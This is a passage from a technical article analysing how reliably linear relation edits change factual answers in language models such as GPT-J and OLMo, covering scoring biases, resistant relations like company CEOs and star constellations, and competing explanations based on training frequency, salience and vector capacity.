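If a relation has only two possible objects, an edit that erases the subject's information would score about 50% on the strict test, because the model's default answer would be the target half the time. Four of the six bias relations, such as occupation and gender, have only two objects. Their scores of 94% to 100% are well above 50%, but producing the right one of two objects is easier than producing the right one of 24 capitals.

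This has little effect on the overall average. Without the four relations, mean edit success is 79% instead of 81%. Without all eleven relations that have six or fewer objects, it is 77%. Hernandez and colleagues show a random-guess baseline beside their faithfulness scores, and a similar baseline for edit success would make the scores of individual relations easier to interpret.

### Choosing settings on the test data

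Hernandez and colleagues do not describe testing the best layer and rank from their search on held-out pairs, so the published rates appear to be the best results of the search. Such rates are too high on average, because luck usually contributes to the best result.

The effect can be large when there are few tests. Suppose every setting has a true success rate of 80% and the experimenter tests each one on ten edits. Each setting then has an 11% chance of a perfect score. If the experimenter tries ten settings and their results are independent, there is a 68% chance that at least one gets a perfect score, so the experimenter would probably report 100% for a method that works 80% of the time.

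In the real search, neighbouring layers and ranks give similar results, so there are far fewer independent attempts than combinations. The larger relations also have hundreds of test subjects, so chance can raise their scores only a little. The bias should be greatest for relations with ten or twenty subjects, and several of these have scores near 100%.

Averaging over 24 draws of examples may not solve the problem. Hernandez and colleagues report a standard deviation for the chosen ranks, for instance 68 ± 43 for capitals, which suggests that the search picked a new best rank for each draw. If so, chance tends to inflate the best score in each draw, and averaging those scores doesn't remove the bias.

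Two observations suggest that the bias is moderate. First, the edit's success rate tracks that of full substitution across layers, and full substitution has no rank to tune. Second, *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* uses one rank (192), one pair of layers and one edit strength per model for all relations, and it estimates the directions on half of the data and tests them on the other half. This leaves much less room for fitting settings to noise, and the edits still succeed 78% to 86% of the time, although on the looser test.

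A simple remedy would be to choose the layer and rank on half of the subject pairs and report success on the other half. The halves should share no subjects, since the same musician can appear in many pairs.

### Testing only on facts the model gets right

The last source of inflation is keeping only facts GPT-J already gets right, which are probably the better-known ones. Merullo and colleagues found that edits succeed more often in relations whose subjects and objects appear together more often in the training data. If the same holds within a relation, the filter selects the musicians whose predicted attributes are easiest to edit.

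The filter also complicates comparisons between models. LLaMA-13B correctly names the mothers of over three times as many people as GPT-J, so its test set includes more obscure people. A more knowledgeable model could get a lower edit success rate simply because its test cases are harder. A fair comparison would score both models only on the facts that both answer correctly.

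## Which relations resist the edit

On GPT-J, edits to a country's capital succeed 99% of the time, but edits to a company's CEO succeed only 31%. Six of the 46 relations have success rates below 50%. The table lists these six first, followed by nine others for comparison, with the layer and rank that Hernandez and colleagues chose for each.

| Relation | Distinct objects | Layer | Rank | Faithfulness | Edit success |
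|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon and its evolution | 44 | 7 | 206 | 15% | 25% |
| Star and constellation | 31 | 8 | 152 | 41% | 27% |
| Person and father | 968 | 8 | 217 | 7% | 28% |
| Company and CEO | 287 | 6 | 173 | 6% | 31% |
| Person and mother | 962 | 6 | 170 | 14% | 39% |
| Company and headquarters | 163 | 6 | 126 | 21% | 49% |
| Product and company | 30 | 4 | 158 | 31% | 54% |
| Superhero and archenemy | 90 | 11 | 192 | 30% | 60% |
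| Superhero and real identity | 100 | 8 | 228 | 44% | 71% |
| Musician and instrument | 6 | 9 | 198 | 59% | 76% |
| Adjective and antonym | 95 | 8 | 243 | 69% | 86% |
| Person and university | 69 | 4 | 153 | 64% | 91% |
| Verb and past tense | 76 | 11 | 182 | 95% | 97% |
| Country and capital | 24 | 3 | 68 | 88% | 99% |
| Occupation and gender | 2 | 4 | 34 | 98% | 100% |

The order of the first four rows means little, because their rates differ by at most 6 percentage points and each has a standard deviation of 4 to 8 points across draws of the example subjects.

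The choice of layer and rank doesn't explain the failures. All six relations use layers 6 to 8, close to the dataset median of 6. Their ranks are above the median of 114, but antonyms have the highest rank of any relation and a success rate of 86%.

The tests include only facts that GPT-J gets right, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the resistance either. The model also does well on some of these relations, naming the right constellation for about 276 of 362 stars and the right evolution for about 29 of 44 Pokémon.

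Some of these relations are easier on a newer model. Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness, though not edit success, on OLMo-3-7B:

| Relation | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Company and CEO | 6% | 5% |
| Person and father | 7% | 7% |
| Person and mother | 14% | 7% |
| Pokémon and its evolution | 15% | 32% |
| Company and headquarters | 21% | 54% |
| Product and company | 31% | 68% |
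| Star and constellation | 41% | 47% |

Layers and slope factors were selected differently in the two experiments, so small differences between the columns mean little. Still, faithfulness more than doubled for headquarters, while it stayed near zero for CEOs and parents.

### Are large sets of names to blame?

The least faithful relations tend to have the names of people or companies as objects. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer LMs*, Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these sets of names are too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer, so it may use a more complicated procedure over several layers. On their project page, they make the stronger claim that the model cannot encode these sets in a single state.

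They offer this as an explanation for low faithfulness. Since faithfulness and edit success usually go together, it might explain failed edits too. Grouping the 46 relations by their number of objects gives some support:

| Distinct objects | Relations | Mean edit success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 11 | 94% | 76% to 100% |
| 8 to 32 | 21 | 84% | 27% to 99% |
| 44 to 100 | 10 | 77% | 25% to 99% |
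| 163 to 968 | 4 | 37% | 28% to 49% |

All four relations with more than 100 objects are among the six that resist the edit. Among relations with 100 or fewer objects, the number of objects does not reliably predict whether the edit succeeds. The relation between stars and their constellations has 31 objects and an edit success rate of 27%, while the relation between people and their native languages has 30 objects and a rate of 87%.

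Antonyms are good evidence against size as the sole cause, since they have 95 objects and edits succeed 86% of the time. All 95 begin with different tokens, so a shared prefix such as "un" can't have inflated the score. Superhero identities are evidence against both parts of the suggestion, because their objects are 100 names of people and edits still succeed 71% of the time. Universities are a weaker counterexample, even though edits succeed 91% of the time, because so many of their names begin with the same word. OLMo-3-7B answers "University" for 54 of the 91 people in that relation.

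Names of people and companies don't account for all the failures either. The objects of the headquarters relation are cities, and the other two exceptions involve constellations and Pokémon. However, the relation between products and companies has only 30 objects, all company names, and reaches just 54%, so names may be hard to edit even when there are few of them.

A more basic problem is that the number of objects partly reflects how many pairs someone collected. Each person has one father, so a list of 991 people produces 968 fathers. The dataset has 24 capitals because it lists 24 countries, but the world has nearly 200 capitals, more than the dataset's 163 headquarters cities. Cutting the list of people to 24 would not make any one edit easier, because W would still come from eight examples and the edited model would still choose from its whole vocabulary. The number of answers the model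 has to tell apart in general might matter, but the dataset does not measure it.

The capitals in the dataset may also be unusually easy. Rohweder and colleagues tested the capital map on OLMo-3-7B with nine countries from the dataset and 13 others that are rarer in text. The model itself gave the correct capital for all 22, but the map was right for seven of the nine and only five of the 13.

Rohweder and colleagues also tested a related measure, the average number of subjects per object. Across 28 relations, its rank correlation with faithfulness was 0.36 (p = 0.064). Eight relations have about one subject per object, and their faithfulness ranges from 5% for CEOs to 92% for largest cities, so having a different answer for every subject evidently doesn't prevent a relation from being linear. They still think the number of answers matters at the extremes. A map can be right by elimination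 when there are only two or three possible answers, and faithfulness is close to zero when there are hundreds of nearly unique ones, whatever the subject state contains.

Theory suggests that a subject's vector can store a relation with many possible answers in relatively few numbers. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* proves that a one-layer transformer can store every relation's answers in the subject's vector, using a block of 6 log₂ N numbers for each relation with N possible answers. This is about 30 numbers for 31 constellations and 60 for 968 fathers, while GPT-J's states have 4,096. In the paper's experiments, small models learned 16 relations with 4,096 possible answers each, using vectors of only 128 numbers, and linear maps could read the answers from those vectors almost perfectly.

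These small models had nothing else to learn and saw each fact many times, so GPT-J may not store its facts this efficiently. But if linear storage is this efficient, 968 fathers are not obviously too many for a single state. Size may still explain why the four largest relations resist the edit, though three of them also have people's names as objects. Testing a relation with several hundred familiar answers that aren't people's names would help separate the effect of size from the effect of names.

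### How to locate a failure

An edit can fail at several points between the dataset and the model's output. These checks narrow down the cause, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Do the objects share first tokens?** Count the distinct first tokens among the objects, and the distinct top tokens among the model's own answers. If there are few of either, high scores mean little, and the test should compare complete answers.
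2. **Does the model know the facts?** Let it write out the whole answer, since a correct first token may be only a common first name. If it knows few of the facts, there are few subjects to take targets from, and the success rate describes a small and probably untypical group.
3. **Does full substitution change the answer?** Try it at every layer. Success at some layer shows that changing one state can be enough. If it fails everywhere, repeat it with the states at all the name's tokens. Success then means that the other tokens of the name also carry the answer.
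4. **Does the map predict unseen subjects?** Measure faithfulness on subjects that played no part in estimating the map or choosing its settings. If it is low, train a linear map on many more examples. If the trained map predicts well, the estimate from derivatives was poor. If it also fails, the relation is probably not linear at that layer.
5. **Does edit success peak at some rank?** A rise followed by a fall is normal, and the peak is the rank to use. If success is still rising at the highest rank tested, the search stopped too early. If it is low at every rank, a different rank will not help.

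The third and fourth checks are most useful together:

| | The map predicts well | The map predicts poorly |
|---|---|---|
| **Full substitution works** | The inverse is the likely problem, so vary the rank and the length of the edit | The map is the likely problem |
| **Full substitution fails** | The subject state contains the answer, but the model also gets it from elsewhere | One state is not enough, so a better map will not rescue the edit |

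Wrong answers from the model and the map can also help explain why an edit failed. An unchanged answer from the model suggests that the edit was too weak or came too late, while an answer of the right type that is neither the original nor the target suggests that the edit overshot or pointed in the wrong direction. When the capital map itself failed on OLMo-3-7B, it often repeated the country's name, as for Kazakhstan, or gave a famous city associated with the country, such as Paris for Morocco. In both cases the map had extracted information about the right country but not its capital.

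### Company CEOs

Some CEOs share a first name, but this can only make the edit look better than it is, so it doesn't explain a low score.

GPT-J correctly names the CEOs of enough companies for a test. Hernandez and colleagues report 69 such companies in one place and an average of about 90 in another, both well above the number of test subjects for capitals.

They do not tabulate the success of full substitution for CEOs, but a similar experiment gives some idea of what to expect. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) took the state at the last token of a company's name in a Wikipedia sentence. They inserted it into a separate prompt asking for the CEO, replacing a placeholder for the company. The new prompt contained no other information about the company.

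GPT-J named the right CEO 48% of the time, averaged over the layers the state came from. In the same test, it named an athlete's sport 46% of the time, although edits to sports succeed 94% of the time. A company's state therefore seems to help GPT-J find the CEO about as much as an athlete's state helps it find the sport. This is evidence against the claim that the model can't encode such large sets in one state.

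The scoring was generous, however. An answer counted as correct if inserting the state at any one layer produced the right name within the next 20 tokens. Some of the original sentences may also have mentioned the CEO before the company, in which case the company's state could have picked up the name from that mention.

The CEO relation clearly fails the fourth check. Hernandez and colleagues found no linear method with more than 6% faithfulness for CEOs, whichever layer or examples they used. They conclude that GPT-J uses a more complicated, non-linear procedure. The Patchscopes result fits this conclusion, since GPT-J's own layers can process the state non-linearly, which a single matrix cannot do.

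But they estimated all of their linear methods from eight examples, so they haven't ruled out a better linear map. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* used far more data, training maps on newer models for six attributes of 1,312 companies. Averaged over the attributes, the right token ranked first 51% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 59% on Qwen3-14B. The attributes include founders and headquarters but not CEOs, and the averages don't show how well the maps worked for founders alone.

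Ghandeharioun and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, which identified the CEO only 5% of the time. This result is weak evidence about whether the relation is linear, because a classifier can choose only among the CEOs in its training data, and nearly every CEO in the dataset belongs to just one company. The relation map isn't limited to those CEOs, because the decoder head can turn the map's output into any token.

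A different rank is unlikely to make the edit work, since 31% is already the best result from the search over layers and ranks. On the published evidence, the problem is probably the map. Full substitution on the same companies would show whether a better map could help.

Oddly, the edit works 31% of the time even though the map predicts the CEO only 6% of the time. One reason may be that the edit starts from an object state that already contains the target CEO, while the map has to find the right name from the company alone. The edit may also work partly by passing the new name through routes unrelated to CEOs. One could test this by computing the same edits with a matrix from an unrelated relation. If they succeeded just as often, the 31% would not be evidence of any linear structure specific to CEOs.

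### Stars and their constellations

Edit success is usually higher than faithfulness, but for stars it is much lower, at 27% against 41%.

The early checks show no problem with the constellation relation. The 31 constellations have 29 distinct first tokens, and GPT-J gets most of the answers right. The linear map is mediocre but far better than the one for CEOs.

The state at the end of a star's name may not contain enough information to identify its constellation. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted the state into a new prompt, GPT-J named the right constellation only 18% of the time. Their linear classifier also scored 18%, whereas for CEOs GPT-J's layers extracted much more information from the state than the classifier did. The classifier is a fairer test for constellations than for CEOs, because each constellation has about 12 stars in the dataset and the right answer is usually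 in the training data.

The star names may explain the unusual pattern in the scores. One star in the dataset is "rho01 Cnc", where "Cnc" is the astronomers' abbreviation for Cancer. GPT-J may not need to recall a fact about the star, because it can work out the constellation from the abbreviation. If the tokenizer splits the abbreviation, the final token of the prompt can attend to several pieces of it, but the edit changes only the last one. The edit would then be less effective because the other pieces still point to the old constellation. Faithfulness would be unaffected, since it only requires the answer to be readable at the abbreviation's last token.

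OLMo-3-7B has trouble with these names. Rohweder and colleagues decoded its state for "rho01 Cnc" and found "machining", "CNC" and "manufacturing", which are terms from computer-controlled machining. When the model writes freely about the stars in the dataset, it mentions the right constellation for 48% of them. But when Rohweder and colleagues decoded the model's state for each star without asking for a constellation, the right one was among the top five tokens for only 6%.

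A less interesting explanation is that a few constellations account for many of the stars. A map biased towards those few could then be faithful for many subjects, while edits towards the rarer constellations would mostly fail. Breaking down the success rate by target constellation would test this. Full substitution would test the other explanation. If replacing only the last token fails but replacing every token of the name works, the answer comes from the whole name. This comparison requires two stars whose names have the same number of tokens.

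### Years, spaces and spelling

Tokenization can also make a difficult relation look easy. LLaMA-13B splits years into digits, so scoring only the first token would count almost any year as correct. Hernandez and colleagues therefore did not estimate maps for the two relations about presidents' years on that model.

OLMo-3-7B has a less obvious version of the problem. Rohweder and colleagues initially measured 100% faithfulness for both birth years and election years. The tokenizer had split 1743, with the space before it, into a space, "174" and "3". The score was perfect only because the model and the map both had a space as their top token for every president.

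The researchers ended the prompt with a space so that the next token had to be part of the year. Faithfulness then fell to 74% for birth years and 79% for election years. Without this fix, these two relations would have lowered the study's main correlation from 0.74 to 0.42. The corrected scores still don't measure whether the exact year is right, because a token like "174" gives only the decade.

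More generally, a model that gives the same answer for every subject is trivially easy to approximate, since a constant is enough. Valer and colleagues propose a score that detects this:

collapse = 1 − H(average of the model's probabilities) + average of H(the model's probabilities)

H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the model always gives the same answer with certainty, both entropies are 0 and the score is 1. If it is certain each time but its answers are spread evenly over the options, the first entropy is 1, the second is 0 and the score is 0. The score covers only answer tokens chosen in advance, so a list of years would have left out the space. Counting the distinct top tokens over the whole vocabulary would have revealed it.

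Spelling causes smaller errors in both directions. In the tests on capitals and largest cities, OLMo-3-7B wrote "Sao" for "São" Paulo, which first-token scoring counts as wrong. "Delhi" also fails because the dataset has "New Delhi". For Palau, a bare "N" passes because it is the first token of the capital, Ngerulmud. Scoring the full continuation would fix all three.

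## Why some relations resist

A poor relation map can make an edit fail, and two groups suggest why the map is good for capitals but poor for CEOs. Merullo and colleagues link the difference to how often a subject and its object appear together in the training data. Rohweder and colleagues link it to salience, meaning how strongly the subject state already points to the attribute before the prompt mentions a relation. Theoretical work gives reasons to expect linear relations, but offers less explanation for the exceptions.

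### Training frequency

The OLMo models are suited to this question because their developers released the training data, checkpoints from many stages of training, and tools for reconstructing the exact training batches. Merullo and colleagues measured edit success on OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J for 25 factual relations (24 in some analyses). They left out the relation between landmarks and their continents because 74% of the answers are Antarctica.

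They searched about 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's training text for 10,488 subjects and objects, and counted a co-occurrence whenever a training sequence contained both a subject and its object. The sequence might not state the fact, since it could mention Miles Davis and someone else's trumpet, but earlier work had found this proxy quite accurate for factual relations. They repeated the count for eight OLMo checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. GPT-J's training batches were not available, so they counted whole documents containing both terms instead. On OLMo, the two ways of counting correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.99).

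Edit success correlates at 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appear together. The correlation is lower for how often the subjects appear (0.66) and how often the objects appear (0.59), so being mentioned alongside the attribute seems to help more than fame alone. The model's accuracy with five demonstrations also tracks edit success less closely than co-occurrence does, with a correlation of 0.74 on OLMo-7B.

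Edit success averages above 90% once a relation's pairs have appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The threshold is highest for the smallest model, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

The thresholds hold at every stage of training. The 41-billion-token checkpoint comes after only 2% of the data, so at a steady rate, a pair would need about 50,000 co-occurrences in the full data to reach 1,000 by then. Relations that have passed the threshold by that checkpoint usually have high edit success already, which helps rule out the possibility that co-occurrence and edit success correlate only because both grow during training.

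Passing the threshold seems sufficient but not necessary for a linear map to form. The paper's conclusion says relations below the threshold will not have linear maps, but its abstract says linear maps also form in other cases.

The clearest example of a rare relation is between stars and their constellations, which appear together about 21 times on average in the training set. OLMo-7B names the right constellation 84% of the time, but edits succeed only 44% of the time. Merullo and colleagues found only one other relation, products and their companies, where accuracy is far above edit success, and its pairs are also rare. How the model recalls these facts is an open question.

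However, the constellations may be a misleading example. Some star names contain an abbreviation of the constellation's name, which could let OLMo-7B answer correctly, and still do so after an edit to the last token, even if the full names rarely appear together.

Merullo and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes linearity, because they could not afford to train models on altered data. Frequent pairs also differ from rare ones in other ways. For instance, countries often appear with their capitals, but they also tend to have short, unambiguous names. The correlation was weaker (0.42) for eight commonsense relations, perhaps because co-occurrence is a poor proxy there. A model can learn what a historian does without encountering "researching history" and "historian" together.

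For objects in relations left out of the fitting, about 70% of the training-data counts estimated from edit success and the other measurements were within a factor of ten of the true count. Estimates based only on the model's probabilities and accuracy were barely better than guessing.

For co-occurrences, the method was barely more accurate than always guessing the average. This counts slightly against the frequency explanation, since co-occurrence is the count that best predicts edit success across relations. The estimates also depended heavily on the subject. For Princess Diana, whose name appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, the method estimated 5,826 occurrences from the facts about Prince William and 131 from those about Prince Harry.

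### Salience and the entity lens

Rohweder and colleagues tried to predict a relation map's faithfulness without using the relation at all. Their tool, the entity lens, is adapted from the Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues, which averages Jacobians over a wide range of text. To apply it to companies and their CEOs:

1. Take several reference companies and put each into the prompt "{} is known for", with the company's name replacing the braces.
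2. For each one, take the Jacobian Jᵢ of the final state with respect to the company's state sᵢ after layer 17.
3. For a new company with state s, compute the average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ).
4. Apply the decoder head to the result, which ranks every token in the vocabulary.
5. Find the rank of the token that the model gives when asked for this company's CEO.

The relation's score is the negative median of the logarithm of this rank. Only step 5 involves CEOs, and steps 1 to 4 would be the same for any other fact about companies. The lens is essentially the subject-dependent part of a relation map, estimated from a prompt with no specific request.

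Across 28 relations on OLMo-3-7B, the score has a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. Converting some of the scores back to ranks shows how large the differences are:

| Relation | Median rank of the model's answer | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| City and its country | 3 | 89% |
| Country and capital | 7 | 88% |
| Athlete and sport | 17 | 95% |
| Musician and instrument | 52 | 89% |
| Landmark and continent | 270 | 92% |
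| Star and constellation | 3,200 | 47% |
| Person and father | 5,100 | 7% |
| Person and university | 24,000 | 59% |
| Country and currency | 31,000 | 40% |
| Company and CEO | 32,000 | 5% |

OLMo-3-7B's state for a country ranks the capital near the top of everything the country evokes, while its state for a company ranks the CEO about 32,000 places down. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that linearity depends largely on what the subject state contains and less on the relation itself. Adjusting for the number of subjects per object and for how common the answer tokens are raises the correlation slightly, to 0.78. Leaving out any one type of subject, such as people, keeps it between 0.70 and 0.80.

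The correlation could partly come from the shared method. The lens and the relation map both multiply subject states by averaged Jacobians, so anything that spoils one may spoil the other. A separate measure of salience that uses no Jacobians reduces this concern. Rohweder and colleagues had the model write freely about each subject and checked whether the right object came up. The country came up for 96% of cities, but the father came up for only 11% of people. Across the 14 relations they tested, the rank correlation between this measure and faithfulness is about 0.70.

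### Where the lens fails

The lens predicts faithfulness less well on the other six models, and on three of the seven it does no better than applying the decoder head directly to the subject state:

| Model | Correlation, entity lens | Correlation, decoder head alone |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.34 |
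| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The correlation depends heavily on the wording of the neutral prompt. On Qwen3 8B, the original prompt gave a correlation of 0.34. Rohweder and colleagues tried seven variations, which gave correlations from 0.24 for "{} is" to 0.73 for "Entity: {} is known for". The 0.66 in the table comes from adding a line break before the original prompt, which avoids unusually large vectors at the first position. This fix has a technical justification, but they looked for it only after getting a poor result.

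The choice of reference subjects matters too, because the lens subtracts their states. For French speakers, the median rank of "French" was 47 when the eight reference people did not speak French and 665 when they did. A version without the subtraction kept the rank between 55 and 82 and correlated slightly better with faithfulness on OLMo-3-7B (0.77).

The lens's errors also vary with the number of possible answers. Maps for a name's gender or a landmark's continent, which have few possible answers, are more faithful than their lens scores predict. Maps for fathers, mothers and CEOs, which have hundreds, are less faithful than predicted, by 38 percentage points for fathers, so salience doesn't fully account for their low faithfulness.

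Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness but made no edits. Salience probably predicts edit success to some extent, since faithfulness and edit success usually go together. But on GPT-J, which has the most detailed published edit results, the lens predicts even faithfulness only moderately. The lens also uses the subject state from more than halfway through OLMo-3-7B, whereas the best layers for editing GPT-J are all in the first 40% of the network.

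### Names that evoke someone else

The lens is much worse at distinguishing the subjects of a single relation. Within each relation, Rohweder and colleagues correlated the rank of the answer under the lens with its rank under the relation map. The median correlation was only 0.24, and the correlations for universities (−0.40), occupations (−0.39) and instruments (−0.04) were negative.

They attribute part of this to reference competition, in which a name evokes a better-known bearer of the same name. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the top token from the lens is "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for digital whistleblowing work. The last few tokens of a name seem to dominate the state, and "Rolf" is not enough to shift it towards the actor.

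Reference competition could also make an edit fail. If the state at "Thommessen" mostly describes a law firm, the model has to get the actor's attributes partly from its state at "Rolf", which the edit doesn't change. The usual filter removes many such people, because the model tends to get their facts wrong. But some may pass by luck, especially in relations with few possible answers.

### Frequency and salience compared

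Rohweder and colleagues also counted documents in OLMo-3-7B's training data, which allows a direct comparison with frequency on the same 28 relations:

| Predictor of faithfulness | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Entity lens | 0.74 |
| Frequency of the object | 0.57 |
| Co-occurrence of subject and object | 0.46 |
| Frequency of the subject | 0.14 |

Co-occurrence does much worse here than the 0.82 that Merullo and colleagues report, and worse than object frequency. The results don't directly contradict each other, because one study predicts faithfulness and the other edit success. The relations also differ. The 28 include links between a first name and a gender, religion or birthplace, which a model can learn from many people with that name without seeing the name next to the attribute. The earlier study also set its thresholds by pooling its comparison across a wide range of training stages,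 while the later one uses only a finished model.

The lens's higher correlation with faithfulness does not show that frequency is a less important cause. Frequent co-occurrence might make an attribute salient, and salience might make the relation linear. The lens would then predict faithfulness better because it measures something closer to the outcome.

### Subject vectors that contain the answers

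In the construction from *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, every relation is linear because a subject's vector consists of separate blocks of +1s and −1s, one for each relation's answer. For Miles Davis, one block would encode the trumpet and another his birthplace.

The relation in the prompt supplies a number j, and an MLP uses it to select block j. For each block ℓ, the MLP computes a penalty f, which is 0 if ℓ = j and at least 2 otherwise. It then converts each number v in the block to

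max(0, v − f) − max(0, −v − f)

When f = 0, this gives v. When f is 2 or more, both terms are 0, because v is never larger than 1. Adding the blocks therefore leaves only the requested answer. Choosing between relations is non-linear, but for any fixed relation the computation copies one block, which is a linear map. An ideal edit would overwrite that block and leave the others unchanged.

Experiments on small single-layer transformers suggest that training produces something similar. The researchers trained one model, froze it, invented new random facts and calculated subject vectors that should encode them. The frozen model answered many questions about the new facts, so its MLP had evidently learned to select answers instead of memorizing them.

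A control experiment shows that a model can also learn facts without any linear structure in its subject vectors. When the researchers fixed these vectors at random values, the model could still learn all the facts by storing them in its weights, though for 16 relations it needed vectors of 512 numbers instead of 128. Linear maps could then recover nothing from the subject vectors. If large models store some relations this way and never copy the answers into the subject state, those relations would resist the edit even though the model answers correctly. Nobody has shown that large models store the constellation or CEO relations this way.

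Another possible cause is overcrowding, where a model's vectors are too small for the number of relations they encode. In one such model, with 16 relations, accuracy was 59%, and 84% of the errors were correct answers for the same subject but a different relation, compared with 0.4% expected from random errors. If overcrowding explains the resistance in large models, failed edits should often produce another attribute of the same subject, which would be easy to check from saved outputs.

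Linear maps trained on larger models give the theory partial support. On Llama-3.1-8B, they ranked the right token first for 65% of facts about people but only 40% of facts about films. On a separate dataset, maps for the same model scored 86% for the languages people speak and 35% for their birthplaces. These maps don't use Jacobians, so a poor Jacobian estimate can't fully explain why some relations look less linear than others.

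The theory doesn't predict which relations will resist. It assumes that facts are random and equally frequent, so it leaves out differences in frequency and any overlap between relations. Real relations overlap, and Christ and colleagues found that linear maps mostly extract properties that several relations share, such as a country. This suggests another reason, which they don't propose, why the father and CEO relations might resist. Knowing a country helps to answer questions about its capital, language and food, but the name of someone's father is useful for few other questions, so a model gains less from encoding it in a form that many computations can use.

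### When different models must agree

Two models can give the same next-token probabilities and still have different hidden states. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) asked whether a relation could be linear in one such model and non-linear in the other.

The simplest case shows why it usually can't. A token's score is the dot product of the final state f with the token's output vector g. Multiplying every f by an invertible matrix M, and every g by the inverse transpose of M, leaves all the scores unchanged. Suppose the relation is linear in the first model, so that the final state for a subject followed by the relation is f(subject, relation) = A f(subject) + a. Multiplying by M gives

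M f(subject, relation) = (MAM⁻¹) M f(subject) + Ma

so the relation is linear in the second model too, with MAM⁻¹ in place of A. When the vectors f and the differences between the vectors g each span the whole space, and both models use states of the same size, no other kind of change preserves the probabilities.

Some parts of a hidden state may not affect any token's score, and two equivalent models can differ arbitrarily in those parts. Marconato and colleagues prove that a relation is linear in all equivalent models or in none, provided its linear map depends only on the parts that affect the scores.

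Under these conditions, whether a relation is linear depends on the probabilities the model has learned, not on how a particular training run arranged its vectors. That fits an explanation based on training data, though the theorem doesn't explain where linearity comes from. The theorem also requires identical probabilities and a shared vocabulary, which separately developed models don't have. A bigger limitation for the edit is that the theorem concerns final-layer states, while the edit changes an intermediate one. Two models with the same outputs could build up the facts about Miles Davis in different layers.

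Valer and colleagues tested a version of this property on two models, using questions about whole sentences. They trained linear probes on states from the middle layer to reproduce each model's own answers. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1:

| Question about the sentence | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| What tense is it in? | 0.95 | 0.95 |
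| Is it true? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Is it fact or opinion? | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| What language is it in? | 0.98 | 0.62 |

Gemma-2-2B gives nearly the same answer to every fact-or-opinion sentence, so its low score on that relation is weak evidence of non-linearity. The gap between the two models on languages is more informative, since Gemma-2-2B is also much worse at the language task itself. Valer and colleagues expected this because its training text was mostly English. The result fits the idea that relations become linear with enough exposure in training, although the two models also differ in size.

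Linearity also varied with layer and phrasing. Probes for language and tense did well from the early layers, while those for truth and opinion peaked in the middle layers. Writing the prompt about a sentence's language in Italian or Spanish instead of English or Chinese lowered Gemma-2-2B's scores by 12.5 points on average. On Llama-3.1-8B, only Italian made a difference, of 6.7 points. Language, tense, truth and opinion are properties of sentences rather than facts about named subjects, so the layer findings don't carry over to the Miles Davis edit. But the results show that calling a relation linear means little without specifying the model, layer and prompt.

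### How to separate the explanations

Under each explanation, the edit should work when training has put the attribute into the subject state in a form that later layers can use. The explanations could all be right, with frequency as the cause, salience as a symptom and the stacked vector as the mechanism.

The evidence on currencies seems to conflict. On OLMo-3-7B, a country's currency is about as far down the lens ranking as a company's CEO, so salience predicts a poor map. But Merullo and colleagues found that on the older OLMo models, edits to currencies work better than edits to headquarters, CEOs or constellations. The currency relation is only 40% faithful on OLMo-3-7B, so the conflict may disappear once someone measures salience and edit success on the same model.

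The easiest next step would be to take one OLMo model, measure co-occurrence, lens score, edit success and full substitution for the same pairs, and compare subjects within each relation, where both explanations have so far done worst. Comparing musicians with each other, for example, keeps the type of subject and the set of answers the same, so neither can account for the differences.

Testing for causes requires changing the training data. Frequency and salience come apart because co-occurrence is an absolute count, while salience depends on what else the model has learned about the subject. Small models trained on invented people would allow these comparisons:

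| Change | If frequency matters | If salience matters | If room in the vector matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat every fact about a person ten times as often | Edit works better | Little change | Little change once the model has learned the facts |
| Repeat only the person's other facts ten times as often | Little change | Edit works worse | Little change |
| Use smaller vectors | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Edit works worse below some size |

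A larger test could continue training an existing OLMo checkpoint on extra sentences that mention stars with their constellations. Raising all 362 stars in the dataset to 1,000 co-occurrences would take roughly 360,000 sentences, or about 7 million tokens at 20 tokens each, a tiny fraction of the original 2 trillion. The sentences would need varied wording, and a second copy of the model should train on the same number of sentences that mention the stars without their constellations. If edits improved only in the first copy, co-occurrence frequency would have a causal role. If they improved in neither, the spelling of the star names would be the more likely explanation.

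## Side effects and what a successful edit shows

Hernandez and colleagues published four short texts that GPT-J wrote with and without the edit. One is the Miles Davis example. The other three are:

| Prompt | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Siri was created by | "Apple as a personal assistant" | "Google and it has become a huge success within Google Maps" |
| Chris Martin is the lead singer of | "Coldplay", then praise for his talents | "Foo Fighters, one of the most successful and popular rock bands" |
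| What is the past tense of close? It is | "closed. It means it gets closed" | "walked. What is the past tense of read?" |

The first two edited texts read like ordinary sentences about a changed fact. The third also counts as a success, because GPT-J produced the target, "walked". But "walked" could not have been the past tense of "close" in the way that Google could have created Siri. The target is the past tense of another verb, presumably "walk", and the edit transfers it to "close". The edits in the other examples also transfer one subject's attribute to another, and differ only in that the results look more sensible.

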